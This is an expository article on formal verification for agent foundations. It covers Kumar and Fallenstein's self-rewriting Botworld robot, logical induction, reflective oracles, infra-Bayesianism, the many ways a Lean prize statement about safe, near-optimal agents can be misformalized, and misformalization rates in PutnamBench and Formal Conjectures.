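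The theorem prover Milawa lets users replace its entire proof checker if they prove that the new checker accepts only sentences that the old one could also prove. This claim is about provability, not truth, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent users from proving it. A self-replacing agent built this way could become faster, but it could never prove anything that its first version couldn't.

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button eventually, and each version of the agent is satisfied with a proof that the next will get the button pressed. Every version can then leave the job to the next, and nobody presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a post on open problems, model polymorphism avoids both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle, though researchers don't consider it the definitive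 solution.

### A robot that rewrites itself

The 2015 work proved reflection principles but did not verify any self-replacing system. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* describes a grant of $36,750 for Kumar to build toy agents that use such principles. Kumar and Fallenstein chose Botworld, a grid world in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and program other robots. They set out to build a robot that can turn itself into a provably safe robot with the same overall design.

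In the agent models of earlier sections, the policy is outside the environment and returns an action. A Botworld robot's program is part of the world. It is written in CakeML, a programming language with a formal definition and a verified compiler, and at every step it returns an action together with the program to run next. In another set of slides from 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein give the robot's procedure:

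1. Run a default policy, which returns an action and a next program.
2. Run the "suggester", which may propose a different action and program, along with a theorem.
3. Check that the theorem says that the proposal leads to at least as much utility as the default.
4. Use the proposal if the theorem passes the check, and the default otherwise.

The suggester can be complicated, and nobody has to trust it. The "verifier" performs the third step and should be simple enough to trust. The computer scientist Nada Amin has described a similar arrangement in which a language model proposes changes to a system and a proof kernel accepts or rejects them.

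The theorem compares what would happen under two choices, so it needs a definition of what would happen under each. Kumar and Fallenstein use a state with a hole, which is a Botworld state that is complete except for one robot's output. Filling the hole with either the proposal or the default and then running the world gives the history for that choice. The hole also determines which part of the world counts as the agent.

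A robot whose suggester never offers a valid theorem always follows its default, so it passes the test "never do worse than the default". A prize statement for a safe self-improving agent would therefore have to require that the agent accept some improvements, because otherwise a contestant could win with a robot that never changes.

By January 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had formalized Botworld in HOL4 and designed the robot, but had only part of the proof that the design is correct. Their library for model polymorphism was also unfinished, as was Candle, the verified proof assistant that the robot would use to check theorems. They reported two main difficulties:

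- The verifier has to run the suggester's code. Kumar and Fallenstein inserted the code directly into the verifier's program, because a verified way to run code that a program receives as data was still a research problem.
- The suggester's proof has to refer to a complete inner copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism. The time the 2015 library needed grew faster than the number of definitions. They started a second library that avoids much of this work by adding definitions as axioms where possible.

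They estimated that the robot would take another 4 person-years, on top of more than 25 for the tools it relied on. That estimate is now probably too high, because Candle was completed in 2022 and CakeML gained a verified way to run new code in 2023. Language models can also write far more of the proofs, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues' 159,000 lines. But there is no sign that anyone has finished the robot.

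The code is in two public repositories, hol-reflection and Botworld.HOL. Anyone who wants to build on them should first check that they still run. HOL4 is still maintained, with changes to its repository, *HOL-Theorem-Prover/HOL*, as late as January 2026, which makes it more likely that code from 2017 needs repairs. Neither repository is part of an archive whose editors keep old entries working.

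### Prices for unproved sentences

The robot's verifier accepts a proposal only if it comes with a proof. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence in what the program will do before a proof is available. Standard probability theory can't express this partial confidence when the sentence is provable, because it gives every provable sentence probability 1, even before a proof has been found.

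*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes a standard for such degrees of confidence and an algorithm that meets it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) explains the idea with a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If a share costs 50 cents on day n, the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50% that day.

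The full definition has three parts:

- A deductive process lists more and more theorems, so that every theorem appears on some day. A truth assignment is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence listed so far true.
- A trader decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices so far. It must work out this function in time polynomial in n.
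- A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, over all days and all plausible truth assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

A market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it. Suppose that shares of φ and "not φ" each cost 40 cents every day. A trader that buys one of each every day pays 80 cents and is certain to receive $1, so it gains 20 cents a day. A logical inductor can have prices like these for a while, but in the long run the two prices must add up to $1.

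Small omissions would make this definition impossible to satisfy. Suppose an author forgot the lower limit on net worth. Take a sentence φ that the theory neither proves nor refutes, and let one trader buy a share of φ every day while another sells one. If the price is p, the buyer gains 1 − p if φ is true, and the seller gains p if φ is false. These two gains add up to $1 each day, so at least one of the two totals grows without limit. Both truth values stay plausible forever, so one of the traders would exploit the market, whatever the prices. No logical inductors would exist, so a contestant could prove any claim about "every logical inductor".

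Allowing all functions as traders, instead of only those that run in polynomial time, has the same effect. There are uncountably many consistent ways to settle every sentence. In the limit, a logical inductor's prices are probabilities over these ways, and only countably many can have positive probability, so at least one has probability 0. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, a trader can wait until the conjunction of enough of the sentences it makes true costs less than 4⁻ᵏ dollars, then spend 2⁻ᵏ dollars on that conjunction. The trader spends at most $1 in total, but each purchase buys more than 2ᵏ shares, so its possible winnings have no limit. There may be no program that computes this strategy, but in Lean it is still a function.

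The proof that a logical inductor exists relies on each trader's trades varying continuously with prices. Suppose a trader buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. At every price, there is an outcome in which it gains at least 50 cents. If it instead buys 0.5 − p shares at price p, selling when this is negative, it trades nothing at 50 cents, so it can't gain there. In general, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives prices at which a continuous trader can't gain, and the algorithm searches for prices close enough to these.

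| What a formalization needs | What an author can use |
|---|---|
| Sentences and proofs | Foundation, in Lean |
| Deductive process | a new definition, based on Foundation's proofs |
| Prices and plausible truth assignments | short new definitions |
| Continuous trading strategies | a new type of formulas, with a proof that each is continuous |
| Polynomial-time traders | Mathlib's definition, which has little theory |
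| Proof that a logical inductor exists | Brouwer's theorem, in Isabelle's core library |

Logical induction doesn't seem to have been formalized in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, even partially. The closest formalized result may be the theorem about ordinary markets in Coelho's *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (2026). The finite version states that riskless profit is impossible exactly when some probability distribution gives every possible outcome a positive chance and makes all prices fair. If the outcomes are the plausible truth assignments for a finite list of sentences, then prices that allow no riskless profit are probabilities. But a logical inductor may allow riskless profits on any given day. It only has to prevent efficient traders from making unlimited profits over time, which Coelho's theorem doesn't cover.

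### Reflective oracles and infra-Bayesian theory

Two agents that predict each other by simulation can run forever, because each has to simulate the other's simulation. A reflective oracle avoids this. It answers questions of the form "does this randomized program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability of 1 is greater than p, and no if the probability of 0 is greater than 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random.

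A reflective oracle must sometimes answer at random, so defining it as an ordinary function from questions to answers would rule out every reflective oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 if the oracle always said yes, and always output 1 if it always said no. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and then both answers are allowed.

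Critch (2017) lists two uses of these oracles among the highlights of MIRI's research, one as a foundation for game theory and the other as a solution to the grain of truth problem. That problem is to find a set of policies, and a prior over it, such that a policy that is optimal under the prior is also in the set. Reflective oracles don't seem to have been formalized either. Formalizing them would require randomized programs with access to an oracle, and a fixed-point theorem to show that a reflective oracle exists.

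Infra-Bayesian theory deals with environments that are not in the agent's prior. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, based on a generalization of sets of probability distributions. In the simplest case, the agent has a set of distributions and picks the action with the best worst-case expected utility. Suppose the agent in charge of the basement knows only that the probability of a leak is between 0.2 and 0.6. Repairing the pipe has utility 0.7 either way, and leaving it alone has utility 1 without a leak and 0 with one. The worst-case expected utility of leaving it alone is 0.4, so the agent repairs the pipe. An agent that was sure the probability was 0.2 would leave it alone, because the expected utility would be 0.8.

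This simple case has a counterpart in Lean. Coelho proves that, for finitely many states, every coherent risk measure (a standard way to measure financial risk) is the worst expected loss over some set of distributions. No formalization of the full theory seems to exist, and parts of it are unsettled even on paper. The post *infra bayesian logic* tries several ways to give meaning to a logic based on the theory and reports that none of them works, so there is not yet a definition of that logic to formalize.

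## How can a checked theorem say something other than what was meant?

Someone might offer a prize for proving this claim: "There is an agent that never takes a forbidden action and whose expected utility is within ε of the best in every environment of a class." With definitions like those in earlier sections, an author could state it in Lean roughly as follows.

```lean
def value (π : Agent) (E : Env) : ℝ :=
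  ∫ h, u h ∂(run π E)

def best (E : Env) : ℝ :=
  ⨆ π : Agent, value π E

def Safe (π : Agent) (E : Env) : Prop :=
  ∀ᵐ h ∂(run π E), ∀ n, act h n ∉ Forbidden

theorem prize (ε : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) :
    ∃ π : Agent, ∀ E ∈ Envs,
      Safe π E ∧ best E - ε ≤ value π E := by
  sorry
```

"run π E" is the probability measure on complete histories when agent π acts in environment E. A complete history includes hidden facts, such as whether the basement flooded. The function u gives each history a utility, and "act h n" is the agent's n-th action in history h. The symbol ∀ᵐ means "with probability 1", and ⨆ is the least upper bound over all agents.

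Every line of the formal statement seems to match the English, but contestants could prove it with agents that nobody would want. Other mistakes make the statement false for a trivial reason, and the prize-giver has to pay just as much if a refutation also wins.

### Expected utilities that don't exist

The St Petersburg lottery pays 2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each n adds 1 to the expected payment, which is infinite. In Lean, "value" must still be a real number. Mathlib's *Integrable functions* requires an integrable function to be measurable and its absolute value to have a finite integral. Mathlib's *Bochner integral* defines the integral of any other function as 0.

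The lottery therefore has value 0, while a sure payment of 1 has value 1. An agent that takes the lottery with any positive probability also gets value 0. If an environment offers a choice between the two, only an agent that always takes the sure payment is optimal.

The problem is worse for losses. Suppose an agent can pay 1 to insure itself against a loss of 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its value is −1 with insurance and 0 without, so refusing the insurance is optimal. A contestant could exploit this. When every sensible option has negative expected utility, an agent can raise its value to 0 by taking a risk so large that it has no finite expectation.

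Isabelle's integral uses the same placeholder. The convention lets some lemmas hold without conditions. For example, doubling every utility always doubles the integral. But Mathlib proves that the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals only when both functions are integrable. An author who tried to prove that adding 1 to every utility adds 1 to "value" would get stuck, because the lottery's value stays at 0, and would discover the missing condition.

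Some statements, such as "some agent has expected utility of at least 0.9", are safe as they stand. Mathlib proves that a function with a nonzero integral is integrable, so a placeholder cannot satisfy this one. The prize statement is not safe in this way because it compares two values, and either may be a placeholder.

Mathlib has a second integral, for nonnegative functions, whose values can be infinite. Under this integral the lottery has infinite value, but so does a one-in-a-million chance of playing it. Converting infinity back to a real number produces 0 again. The simplest fix is to require that u be measurable and take values between 0 and 1, since every such function is integrable under a probability measure.

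### Rewards that never end

An author might instead define utility as the sum of all rewards, without discounting. According to Mathlib's *Infinite sum and product in a topological monoid*, an infinite sum that does not exist has the value 0. LeanSearch, a search engine for Mathlib, lists a lemma for rewards of at least 0, by which their sum fails to exist exactly when the running total grows without limit.

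Suppose an agent can work each day for a reward of 1 or rest for a reward of 0, forever. If it works every day, its total in Lean is 0. If it works for n days and then stops, its total is n, so working for a single day scores higher than working every day. These totals have no upper bound, and Lean gives the least upper bound of such a set the placeholder value 0, as it did in the definition of regret. So "best E" is 0, and an agent that never works is within ε of the best.

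The same is true of harm. An agent that causes damage of 1 every day has a total of 0, while one that causes damage of 1 only once has a total of −1.

Even some sums that converge get the placeholder. With rewards of 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, the running total approaches about 0.69. But Mathlib's default sum requires every order to give the same result, and these rewards can add up to any number if we rearrange them, so the default sum is 0. An author who wants 0.69 has to choose a summation that adds the rewards in order.

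In Mathlib's *Infinite sums in extended nonnegative reals*, every sum exists, and a reward of 1 a day forever adds up to infinity. That ranks a steady reward above a single finite one, but the total is the same for 1 a day as for 2 a day, and the same whether the agent starts today or in a million days. A discount factor below 1, with bounded rewards, avoids these problems.

Isabelle handles the most common kind of infinite sum differently. It defines the sum as "THE s. f sums s", meaning the unique number s to which the series f converges. If there is no such number, the sum still has a value, but no theorem determines which. Nobody can then prove or refute that a single payment of 1 beats a payment of 1 every day. However, when f diverges, "f sums s" is false for every s, so all divergent series have the same unknown value. A contestant can therefore prove that gaining 1 a day forever is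 as good as losing 1 a day forever. Isabelle also has other definitions of infinite sums, so a reader has to check which one a statement uses.

### The wrong measurable sets

Suppose a basement leaks half the time and a sensor reads "wet" or "dry" accordingly. The agent gets utility 1 if it repairs a leak or leaves a dry basement alone, and 0 otherwise. An agent that acts on the reading gets 1, and one that ignores it averages 0.5.

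In Lean, the author must specify which sets of readings are measurable. The smallest choice, written ⊥, contains only the empty set and the set of all readings. Mathlib's *Markov Kernels* includes a lemma that a kernel returns the same measure for two inputs if no measurable set separates them. With ⊥, every agent must therefore respond to "wet" and "dry" in the same way. The best value falls to 0.5, and a contestant can win with an agent that ignores the sensor. If the author mistakenly chooses ⊥ for actions, no measurable set separates forbidden actions from allowed ones. Lean then assigns the forbidden actions the probability of the smallest measurable set that contains them. That is the set of all actions, which has probability 1, so no agent is safe and a contestant can refute the statement.

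The largest choice, ⊤, makes every set measurable. This is right for a sensor with finitely or countably many readings, but not for a thermometer that can show any real number. The distribution of its readings would have to assign a probability to every set of real numbers. Neither Lean nor standard set theory can prove that such a distribution exists unless it puts all its weight on countably many points. The class would therefore exclude thermometers with normally distributed errors, without any warning.

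Lean Machine Learning's definitions rule out both mistakes by requiring standard Borel spaces. In such a space, measurable sets separate any two points, and a countable collection of sets generates all the measurable ones. The definitions also require Markov kernels, which exclude the "policy" that gives every set of actions measure 0. Mathlib has a weaker condition, `IsZeroOrMarkovKernel`, which would allow this policy.

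### Agents that no program can run

The prize statement only requires an agent to exist as a mathematical function. Suppose environment Eₙ shows the agent the n-th program and gives a reward of 1 if the agent correctly says whether the program halts. No program can answer correctly for every n, but Lean's axiom of choice lets a contestant define an agent that does. For the class of all these environments, the statement has a short proof that gives no information about agents anyone could build.

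Requiring computable environments would not help. Each Eₙ has one correct answer, so a simple program can give the rewards, even if nobody knows which program it is.

To repair the statement, we can require the agent to be computable and, if it may act at random, require a program that computes its probabilities. For any ε below 1/2, no such agent succeeds in every Eₙ, because it would have to answer correctly with probability above 1/2 each time, and we could then solve the halting problem by computing those probabilities.

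Requiring the agent to be computable has no effect if there are only finitely many possible histories. If the only environments are E₁ to E₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, some program contains a table of the million correct answers, so a computable agent exists. The proof that it exists doesn't provide the table. Limiting the running time doesn't help much, because looking up an answer is fast. The author has to limit the length of the program or allow infinitely many histories.

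### Conditions that nothing satisfies

If the class of environments is empty, a statement that begins "for every E in Envs" is true of any agent, so any agent a contestant submits wins. An author may define an empty class by accident, by listing conditions that conflict. For example, the conditions might require that every environment eventually switches the agent off and that every reward is positive. Each sounds reasonable, but no environment satisfies both, because Lean's histories are infinite and all rewards after the switch-off are 0.

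*Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports an error of this kind. The project, which began at Google DeepMind, is a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required the i-th coefficient to be odd for every number i. All coefficients above a polynomial's degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. The corrected version applies the requirement only up to the degree.

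A theorem's conditions may also rule out all but trivial cases, as the independence axiom does when it allows weight 0. Similarly, a class of environments might contain just one environment, with a single allowed action.

An "if" in the wrong place can have the same effect. Suppose the author replaces "∧" in the prize statement with an arrow:

```lean
∃ π : Agent, ∀ E ∈ Envs,
  Safe π E → best E - ε ≤ value π E
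```

With an implication arrow between the two conditions, the theorem states only that there is an agent which, if it is safe, is close to optimal. An agent that always begins with a forbidden action is never safe, so it satisfies this statement in every environment where such an action is available. The arrow is correct after "for every agent", but after "there is an agent" it should be "and".

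An author can guard against these mistakes by proving three small theorems alongside the statement. The first shows that an interesting environment, such as the leaky basement with a rule against covering the sensor, belongs to the class. The second shows that, for small ε, some safe agent does not meet the statement's condition there, so the environment isn't trivial. The third shows that an agent which covers the sensor does not meet the condition either. If the condition were written with the arrow, the third theorem would be false, because an unsafe agent would always meet the condition.

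### Forgotten cases

Formal mathematics includes the trivial cases that informal mathematics leaves out without mention. If one environment in the class forbids every action, no agent is safe in it, and a contestant can refute the prize statement in a few lines. The author should require that every environment always allow at least one action.

The number 0 is another common source of errors. An author who prefers average rewards might require that, for every number of steps T, the agent's average over the first T steps be within ε of some target above ε. For T = 0, the average is 0/0, which Lean evaluates to 0. This is more than ε from the target, so the statement is false. In *Formal Conjectures*, a definition of groups with polynomial growth required the number of elements within n steps of the identity to be at most C·nᵈ for every n, including 0. At n = 0 this bound is 0 for any positive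 d, but the identity is always within 0 steps of itself, so the count is 1. The corrected definition starts at n = 1.

Excluding 0 would not be enough for the average rewards. An agent that has to explore can't do well in its first few steps, so the author probably means "for every sufficiently large T". Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* had to add this condition to a problem of Ben Green's about sums of sets, because Green left it implicit.

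### "Every" and "there is" in the wrong order

Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind the left door in one environment and behind the right door in another. The agent can open only one door and gets no hint. For every environment there is an agent that gets 1, because one agent opens the left door and another opens the right. But no single agent has an expected value above 0.5 in both environments, because an agent that opens the left door with probability p has values p and 1 − p.

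A statement that begins "∀ E ∈ Envs, ∃ π" instead of "∃ π, ∀ E ∈ Envs" allows a different agent for each environment, so the agent can already know which environment it is in. If we leave safety aside and utilities are bounded, this version can be proved in about one line, because "best" is defined as a least upper bound and some agent always comes within ε of it.

In Lean, this error can occur even though the theorem itself looks right.

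```lean
variable (E : Env)

theorem prize' (ε : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) :
    ∃ π : Agent, Safe π E ∧ best E - ε ≤ value π E
```

A "variable" line in Lean saves typing by declaring a name, such as E, once for many theorems. Lean then adds "for every E" to the front of each theorem that uses E, even if the "variable" line is hundreds of lines above it. *Formal Conjectures* describes an error this caused in a problem of Paul Erdős that asks whether certain graphs exist. The set of vertices came from a "variable" line, so the formal statement was about every set of vertices, even one with a single member, when it should have let the solver choose the set. The command "#check" prints a theorem with all its quantifiers, so a reader can see the unintended "for every".

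The position of ε also changes what the theorem means. In the prize statement, "for every ε" comes first, so the contestant may use a different agent for each ε. If it came after "there is an agent", the agent would have to be exactly optimal.

The English sentence also requires a single agent to be both safe and successful. An author who translates its two halves separately gets "there is a safe agent, and there is an agent close to the best". A contestant can satisfy the formal statement with one agent that does nothing and another that breaks every rule.

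### Choices left to the contestant

The contestant can choose anything that the statement introduces with "there is". If the statement began "there is an ε above 0" and utilities were between 0 and 1, a contestant would choose ε = 1, and every safe agent would qualify. A statement that begins "there is a universal machine" has the same weakness, because the contestant may build the machine.

Some prizes require a number as well as a proof, for example the smallest ε for which a suitable agent exists. *Formal Conjectures* explains how a contestant's answer can then change the question. If the problem is to fill the gap in "1 / 2 * 2 = ?", Lean uses both sides of the equation to determine what type of numbers these are. The answer is 1 if they are fractions, but 0 if they are natural numbers, because division then rounds down and 1 / 2 is 0. Lean accepts either answer. The project now defines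 the answer separately and states its type in advance.

The prize-giver can make the same mistake. If they write `def eps := 1 / 2` without a type, Lean treats both numbers as natural numbers and rounds the quotient down, so `eps` is 0. A prize statement that uses `eps` as its tolerance would then require an exactly optimal agent.

A contestant can give a useless answer even when its type is fixed. Asked for the smallest ε, a contestant could answer "the greatest lower bound of all ε for which such an agent exists". The proof would still have to show that this bound works, but nobody would learn what the number is. *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that Lean cannot check whether an answer is mathematically meaningful. A prize-giver could require the answer as a fraction of two written-out integers, but this rule concerns how the answer is written, so a separate program or a person would have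 to enforce it.

### Best among which agents?

In some environments there is no best agent. As in the earlier example with infinitely many actions, suppose the agent names a positive whole number n and gets utility 1 − 1/n. Three natural ways to formalize "within 0.1 of the best" give three different results:

- If "best" is the least upper bound, it equals 1, and an agent that names 10 qualifies.
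- If the agent has to be within 0.1 of every optimal agent, every agent qualifies, because there are no optimal agents. This includes an agent that names 1 and gets nothing.
- If there has to be an optimal agent and ours must be within 0.1 of it, no agent qualifies.

The prize statement takes the least upper bound over all agents, including unsafe ones. If a forbidden action is worth 1 and the best allowed action is worth 0.4, no safe agent is within 0.1 of the best, so a contestant can refute the statement. The English sentence doesn't make clear whether "the best" includes agents that break the rules.

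Restricting the comparison to safe agents introduces another placeholder if the author writes it this way:

```lean
⨆ π : Agent, ⨆ _ : Safe π E, value π E
```

For an unsafe agent, the inner bound is over an empty set, and Lean gives it the value 0. Suppose all utilities are negative and the best safe agent has value −3. If there is even one unsafe agent, the formula gives 0 instead of −3, and no safe agent has a value within 1 of that. If utilities are between 0 and 1, the extra zeros don't change the result.

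It is safer not to define "best" at all, and to compare the agent directly with each of its rivals.

### The repaired statement

With these changes, the theorem becomes:

```lean
theorem prize_repaired (ε : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) :
    ∃ π : Agent, ComputableAgent π ∧ ∀ E ∈ Envs,
      Safe π E ∧
      ∀ π' : Agent, Safe π' E →
        value π' E ≤ value π E + ε
```

The arrow is correct here because it comes after "for every agent π'". The definitions around the theorem also have to change. Utilities must be measurable and lie between 0 and 1, agents and environments must consist of Markov kernels between standard Borel spaces, and an allowed action must always be available. The three small theorems about the leaky basement should accompany the statement.

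These repairs don't make the prize worth winning. If the class contains both environments with the doors, the repaired statement is false for small ε, and a contestant can refute it with the calculation above. The author has to choose a class in which an agent can learn which environment it is in before a mistake becomes permanent, or compare the agent only with others that face the same uncertainty.

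### Which mistakes a library could remove

| Mistake | Would a tested library definition remove it? |
|---|---|
| Utility with no finite expectation | yes, if "value" accepts only bounded, measurable utilities |
| Total reward that diverges | yes, if the definition includes discounting and bounded rewards |
| Wrong measurable sets, or a policy with measure 0 | yes, if it requires standard Borel spaces and Markov kernels |
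| Placeholder for "best" | yes, if it compares agents directly or proves that a bound exists |
| Agents that no program can run | partly; a library can supply the condition, but the author has to use it |
| Empty or trivial class of environments | no |
| Misplaced "if", forgotten cases | no |
| Quantifiers in the wrong order | no |
| Choices left to the contestant | no |
| Best among safe agents or among all agents | no |

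The first two rows depend on what the library defines. Mathlib's definitions of the integral and infinite sum are tested, and they are correct wherever the integral or sum exists. Problems arise when an author uses them to define "value" without adding the conditions for existence. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's results in Isabelle assume bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, so an author who keeps those assumptions avoids both problems. LeanBandits defines regret without such assumptions.

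## Would better libraries prevent wrong statements?

Tested library definitions would prevent some of the mistakes described in the previous section, but not a misplaced "if" or a quantifier in the wrong order. We can see how common each kind is by looking at subjects where the library already exists. Mathlib has nearly all the definitions needed for undergraduate mathematics, and many of those needed for number theory and combinatorics. If missing definitions were the main cause of wrong statements, statements in these subjects should almost always be right.

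### Errors in undergraduate mathematics

Developers use PutnamBench to compare provers, programs that search for formal proofs. The paper *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, 2024) introduced it with 640 problems from the Putnam Competition, an undergraduate contest in the United States and Canada. A team at the University of Texas at Austin had formalized them by hand. The benchmark now has 672.

Logical Intelligence gave its prover, Aleph, both the English text and the Lean statement of each PutnamBench problem. *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that in one run Aleph identified 12 formal statements that did not match the English and proposed corrections. The company says that its staff checked every correction and that PutnamBench accepted all 12. By August 2026, it put the total at 28, about 4% of the collection. It also says that Aleph found counterexamples to 15 statements, so those were false as written.

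The true rate may well be higher, because a wrong statement that is easier than the original problem can be proved without anyone noticing the error. A false statement is more likely to be caught, since failing to prove it gives the prover a reason to compare it with the English.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five other Lean benchmarks, mostly of school and undergraduate problems. Some of their programs look for risky expressions, such as divisions, and try to prove them safe, for example by showing that the divisor is never 0. They report an expression if the proof attempt fails. Other programs search for counterexamples and for hypotheses that contradict each other. Across 13 versions of the benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems, the programs made 4,833 reports, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate of the fault. Ammanamanchi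 and colleagues warn that these counts are not error rates, since several versions contain the same problems.

One of the faulty statements was about a repeating sequence. The author rightly wanted N to be the smallest period, but required that no smaller number be a period and forgot to exclude 0. Every sequence "repeats" after 0 steps, so no sequence satisfied the assumption and the theorem was trivially true.

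Some errors come from the original problem. One source gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The source had exchanged x and u. Even a perfect library would not have prevented this mistake, but checking one example would have revealed it.

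Auditors can be wrong too. One exercise is to prove that, for any linear map on a finite-dimensional space, there is a subspace that has only 0 in common with the map's kernel and that the map sends onto its whole image. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional" but is still true, because the axiom of choice gives every subspace a complement, even in infinite dimensions, and any complement of the kernel is a solution. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the theorem needs the condition, but leaving it out only makes the theorem more general.

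### What went wrong in *Formal Conjectures*

*Formal Conjectures* contains harder problems, mostly from number theory and combinatorics. By May 2026 it had 2,615 statements, and contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations, about one for every nine statements. Some statements needed several fixes, and others may still be wrong, so this ratio is not an error rate either. But the project did sort the errors by type.

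| Type of error | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | the formal version omits a hypothesis that the source states |
| Semantic | 103 (35%) | the author forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
| Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | the source means "for large N" but does not write it |
| Reporting | 15 (5%) | a later paper misstates the original question |
| Syntactic | 9 (3%) | a bracket is in the wrong place |
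| Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | the original question lacks a condition |

Better definitions could mainly have prevented semantic errors, which make up about a third of the total. Many of these come from misunderstanding definitions that Lean or Mathlib already has. The project prints corrected code for ten errors of all types. Only two were in definitions that contributors had written themselves (the polynomials with odd coefficients and the groups with polynomial growth from the previous section). One came from using the wrong Mathlib definition, and the other seven were in the statements. These ten are illustrations rather than a random sample.

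The formal statement of Erdős Problem 274 used the wrong Mathlib definition. A coset is a subgroup shifted by some element, and the problem asks whether a group can be divided into two or more cosets of different sizes, with each element in exactly one of them. A contributor used Mathlib's "Partition", a general definition for many kinds of object. For subgroups, it requires the parts to generate the group, which is weaker than covering it. Take the numbers 0 to 5 with addition modulo 6. The subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} generate all six numbers, because 3 + 4 leaves remainder 1. They therefore count as a partition, though neither contains 1 and both contain 0. The project fixed the error by writing its own definition and using that instead.

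A general definition can also let a typo go undetected. Problem 1054 is to determine whether the limit superior of f(n)/n is infinite, that is, whether f(n)/n exceeds every bound infinitely often. A misplaced bracket made Lean take the limit superior of the claims "f(n)/n = ∞" instead of the numbers f(n)/n. Mathlib's definition applies to claims as well as numbers, and for claims it means that infinitely many of them are true. Since f(n)/n is always finite, none of them is true, and the formal question had the trivial answer "no". If the definition had covered only numbers, Lean would have rejected the line.

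The project drew 100 statements at random from those that were not open problems, and a later audit found that at least 14 did not match their sources. Seven of the 14 were at least as hard as the intended problem, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. Since 43 of the 100 were short tests or basic facts about definitions, the rate of mismatches may be higher for research results.

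### Errors that provers expose

AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, runs on new submissions to *Formal Conjectures* and regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements already there. Most of the results reveal misformalizations when people inspect them.

The question in Problem 918 is whether there is an infinite graph of a certain kind in which every subgraph of a certain size has chromatic number at most ℵ₀, meaning that countably many colours are enough to give neighbouring points different colours. One of the two original papers left out "at most". Without those words, the question is trivial because no graph qualifies, since a subgraph with all its edges removed needs only one colour. Commenters on the Erdős problems website noticed this. A draft formalization considered only induced subgraphs, which keep every edge between the chosen points, and AlphaProof found a trivial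 solution for that version too.

Problem 728 was already trivial in the recorded wording of Erdős's question. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a and b both greater than εn and a + b greater than n + C log n. For any large m, the values n = 1, a = m and b = m + 1 satisfy all of these conditions. The product m!·(m + 1)! always divides (2m)! (the quotient is a Catalan number), and the other conditions hold because m is large and log 1 is 0. The corrected statement also puts an upper limit on a + b that grows with log n, which rules out n = 1. In January 2026 Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof of the corrected statement. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature.

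The formal statement of Problem 124 included an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof did not use that hypothesis, so it also settled the intended question. If the proof had used the hypothesis, Lean would still have accepted it, but the intended question would have remained open.

Provers also miss errors. AlphaProof made 20 attempts on each of the 100 sampled statements, ten with each of two search budgets. It never disproved one, although four cannot be proved as written. These runs used only AlphaProof's search, without the extra learning it can do while working on a problem. But even a perfect prover would not flag the seven statements that differed from their sources and were at least as hard, so somebody has to compare those with the original text.

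### Proofs of an unintended reading

Sometimes the formal statement is reasonable but the English is ambiguous. George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in *Formal Conjectures*, and it settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that these nine came from seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously solved. Among the others, the agent had settled a variant of Problem 138 and two of the three parts of Problem 12.

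The answer to Problem 741 depends on which kind of density is meant. Density is the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. Suppose a set contains 1, then 4 to 7, then 16 to 31, and so on. Its share of the numbers up to N keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so its upper density is 2/3, its lower density is 1/3, and it has no exact density. The agent disproved the problem's first part for exact density and proved it for upper density. It is still open for lower density. Even if a library defines all three densities correctly, the author still has to decide which one Erdős meant.

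In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, an expert made this decision: Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website. The benchmark, from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of 68 formal statements of Erdős problems that Bloom picked from 652 open ones. Fifty of the statements come from *Formal Conjectures*, and where it offered several versions, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. An automated pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. When a problem contained several possible questions, he chose one that captured its spirit, usually the hardest.

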